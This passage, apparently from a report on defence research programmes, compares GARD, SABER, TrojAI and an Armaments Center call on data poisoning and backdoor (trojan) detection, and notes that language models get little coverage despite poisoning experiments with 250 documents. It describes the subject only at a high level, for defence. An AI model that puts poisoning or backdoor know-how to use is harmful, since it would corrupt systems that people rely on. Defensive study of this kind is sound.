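| GARD, DARPA | – | Open to teams that chose poisoning | Main aim, with other defences | Only as part of a wider defence | Known attacks on a shared platform |
| SABER, DARPA | – | – | – | – | Main aim |

The Armaments Center's call is the only effort in the table that explicitly includes checking data sources. The older programmes concentrated on models, which made sense for an organisation that buys models from suppliers and never sees the training data. That focus is less suitable for an organisation building its own face database, because it can record who supplied and who labelled each picture. Those records would also help it trace and remove bad data later, as the study of OLMo 2 showed.

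Language models get the least attention in these programmes, although the experiments with 250 poisoned documents give strong reason for concern about the large datasets used to train them. TrojAI tested detectors on only 12 language models in its April 2024 round. GARD required work on still images and on either sound or video, but made text optional. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) excludes language models from SABER's exercises, which are restricted to models that classify or detect things, such as those that help a vehicle to recognise obstacles.
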